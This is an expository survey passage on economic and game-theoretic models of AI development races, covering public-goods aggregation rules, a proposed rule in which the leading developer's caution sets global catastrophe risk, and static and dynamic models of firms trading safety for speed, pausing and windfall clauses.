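# When the leading AI developer's caution determines the risk for everyone

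## What it means for the leader's caution to set the risk

Companies in several countries are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence, with varying degrees of support from their governments. Many of the people involved think that a sufficiently capable system could cause a worldwide catastrophe. A developer can lower the chance that its own system causes one, for example by testing for longer or holding a model back, but this takes time and money while its rivals move ahead. *Care* is the speed or profit a developer gives up to lower that chance.

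Risk from AI is *leader-determined* if it depends mainly on how careful the most capable developer is, because only the most capable system is dangerous enough to matter. This is one of several possibilities. The risk may instead depend on the least careful developer, which seems the most obvious candidate since one reckless lab might be enough to cause a catastrophe, or on the most careful one, whose methods the others could copy. Which developer's care matters most is also important to people who had no part in building the system, since a catastrophe would hit them too.

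The idea that the leading developer's caution sets the risk for everyone has no single founding text. Parts of it appear in the economics of public goods, mathematical models of technology races and arguments over AI policy. The economics comes first here because economists worked out decades ago how much the outcome depends on the way separate efforts combine.

### Public goods and how efforts combine

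A public good is something that anyone can enjoy, whether or not they paid for it, and that one person's enjoyment does not use up. Some public goods reach every country. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Oxford, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and other institutions, gives a stable climate, the eradication of a disease and a low risk of world war as examples. A low risk of AI catastrophe is also a public good, because nobody can supply it to one country and withhold it from another, and one country's safety does not reduce another's.

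People tend to supply too little of such goods because each can benefit from what others provide without paying for it. Economists call this free-riding. In AI, according to Blomquist and colleagues, a company bears the whole cost of its safety measures but captures only part of the benefit.

The size of the shortfall depends on the *aggregation rule*, which determines how the parties' separate efforts combine into the total amount of the good. The traditional assumption was that efforts add up. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer added two other rules, weakest-link and best-shot. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates all three with the walls of a city. If the defence depends on the overall strength of a single wall, the total is the sum of all the builders' efforts. If attackers will come over the lowest point, the lowest effort determines the total, which is the weakest-link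 rule. If the city has several walls, one behind another, and only the highest matters, the highest effort determines the total, which is the best-shot rule.

Hirshleifer illustrated the weakest-link rule with an island called Anarchia, an example Brooks retells in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*. Each islander builds a dyke along a stretch of the coast. Once the sea tops the lowest dyke, the whole island floods, so anyone who built a higher one has wasted the extra work.

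The incentives differ a good deal between the rules. In Varian's model, each party gains some value if the system holds and pays for its own effort. When efforts add up, or under best-shot, the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work and the rest free-ride. Under weakest-link nobody can free-ride, since slacking lowers the total for the slacker too, and everyone will probably match the effort of the party with the *lowest* ratio. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, expected the least free-riding under weakest-link and the most under best-shot, and their laboratory experiments strongly confirmed this.

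Brooks objects to the island story on the grounds that a nervous islander could build a wall around their whole plot, inland sides included. That islander would stay dry whatever the neighbours did, so the lowest dyke would no longer set everyone's protection. The weakest-link rule therefore holds on Anarchia only if private walls are impossible or too expensive. More generally, an aggregation rule is a factual claim about how harm travels, and it needs an argument in each new case. In a worldwide AI catastrophe, neither careful labs nor bystanders seem able to protect themselves separately, which is why the risk counts as shared, but this doesn't settle which aggregation rule applies.

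### The rules already on offer for AI

Blomquist and colleagues apply three rules to AI safety. "Aggregate efforts" covers work that needs broad participation, such as common standards for safety assessment. They compare this work to the regulation of the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, and warn that developers may move to places with laxer rules. "Weakest link" covers basic safety capacity and monitoring in every jurisdiction where anyone develops or deploys AI, since an unsafe project anywhere could endanger everybody, much as an outbreak in one country can cross borders. "Single best-shot" covers breakthroughs that everyone could use once somebody found them, for instance in formal verification, the mathematical proof that a system behaves as specified.

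None of the three depends on who is ahead. This is a little surprising, because the paper argues elsewhere that leading developers and states have disproportionate power over the outcome and must stay accountable for it. It also warns that talk of a global public good could dilute that responsibility by spreading it over everyone. The paper therefore contains the intuition behind leader-determined risk but no rule that expresses it. An earlier survey from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* by Robert de Neufville and Seth Baum, comes near the same point when it separates problems that depend on a single actor from those that depend on some combination of actors. This still leaves open how the single actor comes to hold that position.

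### The leader rule

Give each developer *i* two numbers. Its capability cᵢ measures how powerful its best system is, including any system it has not released. Its care sᵢ runs from 0 (none) to 1 (as much as anyone could take). Write S for total safety. The familiar rules are then:

- Sum: S = s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ
- Weakest-link: S = min(s₁, …, sₙ)
- Best-shot: S = max(s₁, …, sₙ)

Under leader-determined risk, S = sₖ, where *k* is the developer with the highest capability. If two developers tie exactly, the rule needs a further convention, and the cautious choice is to use the lower of their two care levels.

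The leader rule is unusual because it picks out one developer by capability, then sets everyone's safety by how careful that developer is. Hirshleifer (1985), a short correction to his original article *From weakest-link to best-shot*, gives a general formula that does not cover this case. It ranks the contributions from smallest to largest and attaches a weight to each rank: X = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ. Setting every weight to one gives the sum, setting the first weight to one and the rest to zero gives weakest-link, and putting all the weight on the last rank gives best-shot. No choice of weights gives the leader rule, because the formula ranks people by what they contribute and the leader rule ranks them by capability.

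In a hypothetical example with three labs, Lab A has capability 10 and care 0.7, Lab B has capability 9 and care 0.9, and Lab C has capability 7 and care 0.3. In one case, Lab B reaches capability 11. In a separate case, Lab C does instead. Every lab's care stays the same in both cases.

| Rule | Total safety, A leading | B overtakes | C overtakes | Whose extra care helps while A leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
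| Sum | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 | Any lab's |
| Weakest-link | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | C's |
| Best-shot | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | B's |
| Leader | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.3 | A's |

The sum runs from 0 to 3 here, so its 1.9 is not comparable with the other figures. The last column shows why the choice of aggregation rule matters in practice. Someone who could make one lab slightly more careful would work on C under weakest-link, B under best-shot and A under the leader rule.

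### What follows if the rule holds

A follower's extra care does not improve total safety while it remains a follower. If B went from 0.9 to a perfect 1.0, total safety would stay at 0.7. In Varian's terms, B and C would bear the cost of care that does not affect the outcome, so if they are purely self-interested they take none. A has a reason to be careful, but it weighs the cost only against its own losses in a catastrophe, not everyone else's. Best-shot at least assigns the work to the party with the best ratio of benefit to cost, whereas the leader rule assigns it to whoever is in front, even if B could provide the care at lower cost.

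More hopefully, a leader with a great deal to lose might be a "privileged group". Blomquist and colleagues borrow this term from the economist Mancur Olson to describe an actor with enough at stake, and enough resources, to provide a public good whatever others do.

The conclusion about followers is also weaker when nobody knows who will be ahead when a dangerous system arrives. Suppose A has a 60 per cent chance of leading at that moment, B 30 per cent and C 10 per cent. Expected safety is then 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.72. B's step from 0.9 to 1.0 now adds 0.03, compared with 0.1 if B were certain to lead. A lab that hopes to lead one day may also need years to build the habits and staff that care requires.

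Total safety can also change abruptly when a new developer takes the lead. If C's capability rises from 9.9 to 10.1, C becomes the leader and total safety drops from 0.7 to 0.3, although the systems are almost exactly the same as before and the safety teams haven't changed. This can't happen under the other three rules, because they don't take capability into account. If risk is taken as one minus safety, it more than doubles, but an observer who tracked only the three labs' safety practices would see no change. The change of leader could also go unnoticed for a while, because the frontier includes systems that no outsider has seen.

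So far the example has treated care and capability as unrelated, but they are related. If care slows a lab down, a lab can take the lead by being less careful. Suppose every 0.1 of care lowers a lab's capability by half a point. A and B would then both have capability 13.5 if they took no care, so B trails only because it is more careful. B can take the lead without any new resources by cutting its care from 0.9 to 0.6, which raises its capability to 10.5 but lowers total safety to 0.6. For B to overtake and safety to rise to 0.9, as in the table, B must find its extra capability elsewhere, in more computing power or a better idea. A can respond to B's cut by reducing its own care to 0.5. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) formally models this pressure to skimp on care.

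Other advantages can outweigh this tendency. C is the least careful of the three and still comes last, because even with no care it would reach only 8.5. A rich, careful lab can stay ahead of a poor, careless one for a long time. Blomquist and colleagues also point out that some safety work, such as making systems more reliable, improves performance. A lab would do that work anyway for commercial reasons, so the selection pressure applies only to safety work that slows the lab down.

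More care also slows A down, which complicates the advice one would give it. In the uncertain race, if A raises its care from 0.7 to 0.8, its chance of leading drops by 15 percentage points. If those points go to B, expected safety rises from 0.72 to 0.795. If they go to C, it falls to 0.705. Whether A's restraint helps or harms here depends entirely on which rival gains the points. Arguments that a careful developer ought to stay in front rest on something like the second case, usually without giving numbers.

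### Two assumptions

All of this depends on two claims about the world that the definition takes for granted.

One assumption is that danger arises only at the frontier. C's care of 0.3 doesn't affect the total because a system of capability 7 is assumed to be unable to cause a catastrophe, however carelessly C runs it. Some formal work starts from this assumption. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), for example, the danger depends on the higher of two firms' capabilities. But if any system above a fixed capability level is dangerous, and that level is 6, then all three labs are past it and C's carelessness matters today. A rule much closer to weakest-link would then replace the leader rule. The assumption is most plausible when the threat comes from abilities that only the newest systems have, and least plausible when an older model in careless hands would be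 enough to cause a catastrophe.

The other is that a safe first arrival protects everyone afterwards. If A reaches some dangerous capability safely, C will probably reach it too, perhaps within a year or two, and C's care will still be 0.3. For A's caution to set the risk for everyone, something must happen before then to make C's arrival harmless. A might share methods that make such systems safe and cheap to run, and C might adopt them. A's system might be good enough at defence to contain whatever C builds. Or A, or the government behind it, might stop C from getting there, which is far more aggressive than the word "caution" suggests. Without any of these, A's caution sets the risk only until C catches up.

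## Static race models, in which the winner's safety level decides the outcome

If the leading developer's caution determines the risk for everyone, it matters how careful a leader will be when rivals are close behind. Armstrong and colleagues gave the best-known answer in a 2013 report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published as a journal article in 2016. In their static model, every team chooses its safety level once and the race then ends, so no team can watch a rival and adjust. Later one-shot models mostly keep this structure and change one or two of its parts.

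### The set-up

Several teams compete to build the first AI powerful enough to transform the world. Each has a capability *c* between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely. Each chooses a safety level *s* from 0 to 1, the same scale as care in the leader rule. A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner avoids disaster with probability *s*. Otherwise its AI causes a disaster that ruins every team.

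Capability here means what a team could do if it took no precautions. A team's score is its capability minus the reduction from its safety precautions, and is closer to what the leader rule means by capability when it identifies the leader. Going from no safety to complete safety lowers the score by exactly one point, so capability is measured in units of that reduction. Differences in talent and computing power will often outweigh anything a team can gain by cutting corners if μ is 4, but they can't if μ is 0.5.

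A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here *e* is *enmity*, the loss a team suffers when somebody else succeeds. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who builds the AI as long as nothing goes wrong, while at *e* = 1 it regards a rival's safe success as no better than a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own. They suggest that real teams might reach it gradually, each repeatedly cutting its safety level a little in response to the others' cuts.

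### How much safety a lead buys

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. The leader chooses safety *s*. To win, the follower needs the higher score, so its own safety must be below *s* − Δ, and that is also the most it can expect to gain by winning. If it lets the leader win instead, it gets 1 − *e* with probability *s*, which is worth (1 − *e*)*s* on average. Undercutting the leader therefore pays only if

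*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.

The leader keeps first place if its safety level is at most Δ/*e* and loses the race otherwise. Its best choice is Δ/*e*, or 1 if the lead is large enough to make Δ/*e* greater than 1.

If the lead is 0.3 and enmity is 0.6, the leader can still win with safety as high as 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, a level that carries an even chance of disaster. The follower could win only by lowering its safety to just under 0.2, and it has no reason to do so because letting the leader win is worth (1 − 0.6) × 0.5 = 0.2 to it. If the leader had chosen 0.6, the follower could have won with safety of almost 0.3, which is better for it than the 0.24 it would get by losing. If the lead is halved to 0.15, the leader's highest winning safety level falls to 0.25, and the risk of disaster rises from 50 to 75 per cent although neither team's goals have changed. With a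 lead of 0.6 or more, the leader could choose complete safety and still win.

This agrees with the formula in the paper, which states the follower's condition but omits the algebra. Strictly, the algebra gives the highest safety level the leader can sustain. There are other equilibria in which the follower sets its own safety so low that the leader has to go lower too, even though the follower would regret winning at that level of safety. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) remove this ambiguity by adding some randomness to the race and proving that only one equilibrium then exists. As the randomness shrinks towards zero, the leader's safety approaches Δ/*e*. The follower's approaches (1 − *e*)Δ/*e*, or 0.2 in the example, which is just low enough to match the leader's score. The follower never runs its system, so its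 low safety does harm only by forcing the leader down to 0.5.

If the leader binds itself in advance to complete safety, it loses the race, but the follower needs to go only just below 0.7 to win, so everyone ends up safer than at 0.5. A leader bound to 0.6 makes things worse, because it loses to a follower with safety of just under 0.3. With these numbers, a binding promise lowers the risk only if it is above 0.8. Armstrong and colleagues don't discuss this case, but it follows from their payoffs that a careful leader who gives up first place doesn't always increase the danger. By binding itself to complete safety, the leader reduces its own expected payoff from 0.5 to about 0.28. If a third team is close behind the second, those two will race each other, and safety could still end up below where it started.

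### More rivals, more enmity, more information

The lead varies from one race to the next, so Armstrong and colleagues average the risk over all the capabilities the teams might have, under each of three states of knowledge. With public information, every team knows all the capabilities, and the leader's safety is Δ/*e*, as above. With private information, each team knows only its own capability, and a team of capability *x* chooses safety of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), capped at 1, where *n* is the number of teams.

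In the remaining case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. *Racing to the Precipice* describes this as close to the position of AI researchers at the time, who knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was or which route would work. All teams then choose the same safety level. Lowering it by a small amount raises a team's chance of winning by that amount divided by μ, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more than losing. It also adds risk in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the added risk balance at *s* = μ/(*en*), again up to a maximum of 1.

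For μ = 2, the paper's formulas give these average risks of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Higher enmity never lowers the risk. More teams usually raise it, and under public information this is because the top two teams are closer together when there are more teams. The average lead is μ/(*n* + 1), which here is 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five. Under private information, more teams can lower the risk. With *e* = 0.5 and a wide spread of capabilities (μ = 5), the risk is 3 per cent with two teams and about 1.3 per cent with five. Only teams of low capability take risks in that case, and adding teams makes it less likely that a low-capability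 team wins.

Risk is lowest when teams know nobody's capability, not even their own, because they can't tell whether cutting corners would change anything. Public information is often the most dangerous. Consider two teams with *e* = 1 and μ = 4. If capabilities are public, the leader cuts its safety whenever its lead is under 1, which happens 44 per cent of the time. If they are private, a team cuts its safety only when its own capability is under 2. The stronger team always wins, so the winner has cut its safety only if both teams are under 2, which happens 25 per cent of the time. The average risk is 23 per cent in the public case and 8 per cent in the private one. Doubling μ to 8 roughly halves the chance of a lead under 1, to 23 per cent, but it cuts the chance that both teams are under 2 to 6 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, a case where spreading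 true information does harm.

Secrecy sometimes increases the risk, though. With two teams, *e* = 0.5 and μ = 1, the risk is 56 per cent under private information and 42 per cent under public information. Here, a team that can't see its rival's capability chooses a safety level of only 0.67 even when its own capability is the highest possible, whereas a leader that can see it is half a point ahead takes no risk.

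### When luck decides part of the race

In the original model the highest score always wins, so a tiny cut in safety can decide the race. Research is rarely that predictable, but Emery-Xu and colleagues give the team with the lower score some chance of winning. A number *m*, which they call decisiveness, sets how much the scores matter. At *m* = 0, two teams are equally likely to win whatever their scores. At *m* = 10, a team that is ahead by 0.1 wins 73 per cent of the time.

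With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.6 again, their equations give safety of 0.54 for the leader and 0.35 for the follower at *m* = 10, and the leader wins three times in four. The winner's safety averages 0.49, almost the same as in the race without luck. At *m* = 5 the teams choose 0.82 and 0.64, and the average rises to 0.75, even though the less careful follower wins more often than at *m* = 10. Cutting corners improves a team's chances less when luck matters more, so both teams do less of it. The follower's safety level now also affects the outcome directly, since the follower might win.

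This changes the advice about secrecy. With μ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, public information is riskier than private information only when *m* is above about 6. Below that it is safer, because closely matched teams soon stop cutting corners once a small advantage no longer settles the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the missile race of the 1950s as an example. Soviet leaders boasted of a large arsenal, the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States hurried to build its own missiles. In 1961 the United States learned that the Soviet Union had only 4 missiles, compared with its own 40. They think that credible disclosure might have prevented the race. Because they chose this case to illustrate the mechanism, it is weak evidence that the mechanism is common.

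They also argue that decisiveness tends to rise as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists on all sides were still publishing key results. By 1942 the American and British governments had a much clearer idea of what a bomb required, and secrecy and haste followed. If AI follows the same pattern, the leader will face the most pressure to cut corners just when its system is most dangerous. Belief alone is enough to produce this effect, which is why they warn against hype about rapid and certain progress.

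In the same model, a state that minds a disaster less cuts more corners on safety, and the state racing against it then lowers its own safety too. A developer's caution in a race therefore depends partly on its rival, so its behavior when it had no serious rival may be a poor guide to how it will behave in a race.

A longer lead doesn't reduce the risk in every related model. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models states that must decide whether to deploy a technology before they know how to make it safe. If the rivals are moderately hostile, the trailing state holds back unless it catches up, which fits the idea that a clear lead is safer. If they are very hostile, the shared risk can fall when the trailing state catches up, which is the opposite of what Δ/*e* implies.

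### The number of firms and their budgets

Armstrong and colleagues treat each team's capability as given, so adding a team takes nothing from the others. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, instead assume that the whole industry shares a fixed pool of resources. Each firm divides its portion between safety and speed. Speed improves its chance of being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined here as a system that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Splitting the pool among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed, so AGI comes sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, also finds that each lab races harder as the number of labs grows.

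Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues identify a critical number of firms above which the expected value of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative for the firms, yet they race anyway. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win (UChicago Harris, 2026, an account from the policy school where two of the authors teach). This is one explanation for why some executives warn of disaster while spending billions to achieve AGI first.

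The same critical number of firms determines whether bigger budgets make AGI safer. More resources per firm always make AGI arrive sooner. When there are few firms, more resources can also make it safer, because each firm can spend more on both speed and safety, but when there are many, they make it more dangerous. A limit on computing power could therefore reduce safety in a concentrated industry, which is roughly where one would expect a clear leader. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

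Restraint also hurts a leader less in this model. If one firm can convincingly commit to going slowly, its competitors slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. In the original race without luck, a leader that is slightly too careful loses everything. The difference probably arises because speed in the newer model only improves a firm's chance of being first, rather than deciding the winner. This fits the equations of Emery-Xu and colleagues, in which a follower's best reply to a more careful leader is to take more care itself.

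*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competition can also delay deployment. It finds the familiar rush to deploy when being first brings an advantage, but in some cases firms wait so that they can free-ride on a rival's experiments. The leader would then be doing some of its followers' safety testing.

### Making defeat cost less

Because the leader's safety is Δ/*e*, lowering enmity has the same effect as lengthening the lead. Armstrong and colleagues suggest doing this by building trust, sharing technology or merging projects. In 2020, O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a more specific measure, a *windfall clause*, under which AI firms would promise in advance to give a large part of any enormous profits to good causes. The winner would keep less, so the other firms would have less to regret about losing.

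*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds such a promise to the original model. Suppose that the two teams in the running example each value a donated pound at 60 pence, and that both promise to give away 62.5 per cent of the prize. The clause halves the effective enmity from 0.6 to 0.3, so a lead of 0.3 is now enough for complete safety. The leader gives away most of its winnings but no longer faces an even chance of disaster, so its expected payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.75. The follower's expected payoff also rises, from 0.2 to about 0.53, so both teams would sign.

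Bova and colleagues find that firms usually have more to gain from joining when the race is more dangerous, and that a firm which joined before anyone knew who was ahead would rarely want to leave afterwards. In their version, the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so no firm can profit by staying out. Enforcement is the weak point, since they concede that a winner with transformative AI might be powerful enough to thwart any court that tried to hold it to its promise. They also assume that the prize can be divided. That is reasonable for profits but much less so for a military advantage, which may be what states care about most.

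### The option to pause

In the original model, a disaster is no worse than a rival's victory when enmity is at its maximum. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) drops this limit, so the cost of a catastrophe, *C*, can be greater than the value of winning. Two states compete to build superintelligence, and each chooses either to race, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if it wins, or to pause for complete safety. A state that pauses slows down but may still win.

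A state that fears catastrophe enough will pause whatever its rival does, and a state that is ahead will do so at a lower level of fear. Suppose that the loser gets nothing and that luck plays a modest part (σ = 0.1). A state facing an equal rival that is racing will pause only if catastrophe is nearly nine times as bad as victory is good. With a lead of 0.2, a ratio of about 1.4 is enough. The state behind will keep racing, even if the leader has paused, unless the ratio is at least about 3.6.

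If catastrophe is twice as bad as victory is good, the leader pauses and the follower races. The leader's chance of winning drops from 88 to 62 per cent, but the risk of catastrophe is about 6 per cent, compared with 15 per cent if both raced. Roussel and colleagues call this Subversion, because the less careful state is trying to overtake a responsible one. The leader pauses out of self-interest, but this still reduces the danger to everyone.

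### What these models can show

Nearly all of these results assume that only the winner's safety matters. Armstrong and colleagues build this assumption into the payoffs and point out in a footnote that if a careless team causes a disaster by getting there first, that team was the winner. This is true by definition for the first powerful AI but doesn't cover later ones, a gap that Roussel and colleagues acknowledge in their own model.

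The models therefore show how careful the winner is likely to be if the winner's care determines the outcome. They can't be evidence that it does, because they assume it.

In one extension, Emery-Xu and colleagues relax the assumption that only the winner's safety matters, letting the winner's choice make up a fraction γ of total safety and the loser's the rest. When no state knows any state's capability and enmity is 0.9, moving from γ = 1 to an equal split cuts the safety that each state chooses by 45 per cent, unless it was already at the maximum. A state's own safety choice reduces the risk less when the outcome also depends on its rival, so it chooses less safety. In their simulations with public information, the risk also rises as the loser's share grows. But γ is itself an assumption, and setting its value for AI would require evidence about what followers can do with their systems.

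Nobody knows how many months a lead of 0.3 represents, or how to measure enmity between two real companies on a scale from 0 to 1. The percentages are therefore useful for comparing one kind of race with another, but not for estimating the actual chance of a catastrophe. The direction of some results is more reliable, since having more competitors usually makes the front-runner less careful even in models with quite different mechanics.

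Because the leader chooses its safety level only once, these models also leave out most of what a real leader can do with its lead. In the race without luck, a leader with a small lead commits all of it to safety at once. It cannot slow down for a few months, see how its rival responds and then speed up again.

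## Models that follow the race over time

Whether a leader slows down depends on what it expects its rival to do next, which one-shot models can't describe. In January 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said they would favour a slowdown if every competitor joined in. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from those remarks and ask why firms that would all rather stop might carry on anyway. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, published two months later, they consider firms that can slow down without stopping for good. Both papers model two firms and explore how careful the leader will be when the danger depends only on its position.

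### How far two firms go before they stop

In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms improve their technology at the same constant speed. Either can stop at any time but can't start again. A firm's profits rise as its own technology advances and fall as its rival's does. As long as either firm is still advancing, a catastrophe may permanently end both firms' profits. The *hazard*, meaning the rate at which a catastrophe occurs given that none has occurred yet, depends only on the level of the more advanced technology. Developing the technology is dangerous but using it is not, so once both firms have stopped, they are safe and keep earning profits.

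Let ρ(*x*, *y*) be the proportional rate at which a firm's profits grow as it advances, when its own technology is at level *x* and its rival's is at *y*. Let λ(*x*) be the hazard when the more advanced technology is at level *x*. If the rival has already stopped, advancing for another moment raises all the firm's future profits at rate ρ and risks losing them all at rate λ. The firm should therefore stop once λ reaches ρ. It ignores harm to anyone else, so it will accept a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe in return for a permanent 1 per cent increase in profits.

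Fudenberg and Koh compare the two firms with two imaginary ones:

- A monopolist, whose rival never gets off the ground, stops at the first *t* where ρ(*t*, 0) ≤ λ(*t*).
- An optimist, who is level with its rival and at every moment wrongly expects the rival to stop there and then, stops at the first *t* where ρ(*t*, *t*) ≤ λ(*t*).

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and both know that both are rational, the frontier ends up between these two points in every equilibrium.

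The optimist's stopping point is a ceiling because a firm that stops there can count on its rival to stop too. A firm is in the best position to continue when its rival has stopped for good, but at this point even then the extra profit is no longer worth the risk. Each firm knows this in advance, so it can stop and expect the race to end level. If it continues, the best it can hope for is that its rival doesn't, and that is already worse than stopping. The same reasoning works for more than two firms, since each stop prompts the next.

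The race continues at least to the monopolist's stopping point because, under the model's assumptions, a more advanced rival never reduces the proportional gain from another step. The last firm still advancing therefore has at least as much reason to continue as a monopolist would. The two firms also can't plan to stop together before that point, because each would do better by continuing alone after the other stopped.

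In one of the paper's examples, technology both increases the size of the prize and determines how the firms share it. When two firms are level, each gains 0.8 per unit of advance, of which 0.3 comes from a bigger prize and 0.5 from taking some of the rival's share. A firm far ahead has little left to take, so its gain is closer to 0.3. If the hazard starts at 0.2 and grows at a rate of 0.4, the monopolist stops at about 1.9 and the optimist at about 3.5. The formulas imply a 44 per cent chance of catastrophe before the monopolist stops and a 78 per cent chance before the optimist does. In at least one equilibrium, both firms continue to the optimist's stopping point. If technology had no effect on their shares, they would stop at 1.0, with a 22 per cent chance of catastrophe.

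These percentages apply only to this example, but they show how much of the danger can come from rivalry, even when the firms observe each other perfectly and neither makes a mistake. A higher hazard makes both firms stop sooner.

### Slow news and distrust

Real firms can't always tell when a competitor has stopped, so Fudenberg and Koh add a random delay before a firm finds out. During the delay, that firm keeps advancing, so the one that stopped loses ground and the catastrophe can still happen.

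Their main example has a constant hazard λ of 1, so a catastrophe takes one unit of time on average to arrive in a race. Each unit of a firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α = 0.5, and each unit of its rival's progress lowers them at rate β = 0.25. Firms discount future profits at rate *r* = 0.1. Both would stop immediately if they could be sure that the other would too. Racing until disaster nevertheless becomes an equilibrium if the average delay is longer than

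(λ − α + β)/(*r*α) = 0.75/0.05 = 15 units.

That delay is 15 times as long as the race would last on average before a catastrophe. A joint stop is worth 10 times a firm's current rate of profit, whereas racing for ever is worth only about 1.2 times that rate, so even a slim chance that the rival notices in time makes stopping worthwhile. Shorter delays can trap less patient firms. If *r* were 1, an average delay of more than 1.5 units would be enough. Even then, there are also equilibria in which both firms stop.

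When news travels faster, both firms eventually stop, but each would rather stop second. They hold out against each other for a while, and the frontier goes past the ceiling. Under some further conditions, the expected overshoot shrinks towards zero roughly in proportion to the average delay.

Distrust can do more damage. Suppose each firm thinks that its rival may be a "crazy type" that never stops. If the average delay is two units and the other numbers stay the same, there are three possibilities:

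| Chance that the rival is rational | What two rational firms do |
|---|---|
| Below about 9 per cent | Race until disaster in every equilibrium |
| About 9 to 17 per cent | Either stop at once or race until disaster |
| Above about 17 per cent | Can stop at once, and racing until disaster becomes less likely as trust grows |

In the middle range, a firm will stop if it expects its rival to stop at the same moment, but it won't stop first. Above 17 per cent, it may be willing to stop first. At 50 per cent, the chance that two rational firms race until disaster is at most about 4 per cent.

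These thresholds are so low that firms in this example can restrain themselves even when each thinks the other is probably reckless. But the world still isn't safe, because a firm that never stops will eventually cause a catastrophe whatever its rival does. If each firm has an even chance of being reckless, there is a 75 per cent chance that at least one of them is. A reckless firm need not be crazy, since one that sincerely believed the danger was negligible would behave the same way.

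When trust is low, faster news of a rival's stop can also make things worse, so a modest improvement in monitoring could do harm where a large one would help. Suppose the chance that a rival is rational is about 8 per cent. If the news takes three units of time to arrive on average, the firms can still agree to stop at the same moment. With an average delay of one unit, every equilibrium ends in catastrophe, because a firm loses little by continuing until it confirms that its rival has stopped, and if both firms wait for confirmation, neither will stop. With a delay of half a unit, the news arrives soon enough to make stopping first worthwhile, and the race can end again.

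Both firms advance at the same speed, so the one that stops last is the leader. The hazard depends only on the leader, which is always the less restrained firm. If care means stopping early and nothing else separates the firms, the leader rule and the weakest-link rule imply the same risk. They differ only when some other advantage keeps a careful firm in front.

The results also depend heavily on the assumption that danger ends when development does. Fudenberg and Koh briefly consider a technology that stays dangerous after everyone has stopped developing it. Stopping then prevents only further increases in the hazard, so the optimist compares the gain from advancing with λ′/(*r* + λ), where λ′ is how fast the hazard is rising. With the numbers from the shared-prize example and a discount rate of 0.1, this ratio can never exceed 0.4, while the gain from advancing stays at 0.8, so the optimist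 would never stop. A firm already facing severe danger has less future left to protect, so it has less reason to be careful, an effect the paper calls "nothing left to lose".

### Slowing to the speed of safety

The later paper keeps this lasting danger but lets firms change speed at any time. It also responds to a September 2026 call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for *pacing*, which means slowing capability development so that safety work can keep up.

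In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, each of two firms chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing). A safety threshold represents the state of safety research or the readiness of institutions, and it rises at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a catastrophe can occur, and the hazard stays the same or rises as the gap grows. Existing systems above the threshold remain dangerous during a pause, until the threshold catches up with them.

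The pacing strategy depends on a firm's position:

- A firm that is behind races until it catches up.
- A firm that is ahead races to a chosen distance above the safety threshold, then pauses until safety or its rival catches up. If safety gets there first, it continues at speed *g*.
- Two firms that are level race up to the threshold if they are below it and then both continue at speed *g*. If they are slightly above it, they pause until safety reaches them.

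When safety has fallen too far behind, firms following this strategy would lose too much by waiting for it to catch up, so they never stop racing. Pacing therefore needs to begin before the gap becomes too large.

To find when the strategy is an equilibrium, let α again be the rate at which a firm's profits rise with its own capability, β the rate at which they fall with its rival's, and *r* the discount rate. Since α is greater than β, equal progress raises both firms' profits. If two firms start level on the threshold and pace forever, their profits grow at rate *g*(α − β), and the present value of each firm's future profits is 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)) times its current rate of profit.

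If they race for ever, their profits grow at the faster rate α − β but may end in a catastrophe. The hazard usually rises as the race goes on, so Fudenberg and Koh summarise it in one number, the *effective hazard* λₑ. This is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth exactly as much as it is under the real, rising one. Racing is then worth 1/(*r* − (α − β) + λₑ). Pacing is worth at least as much when

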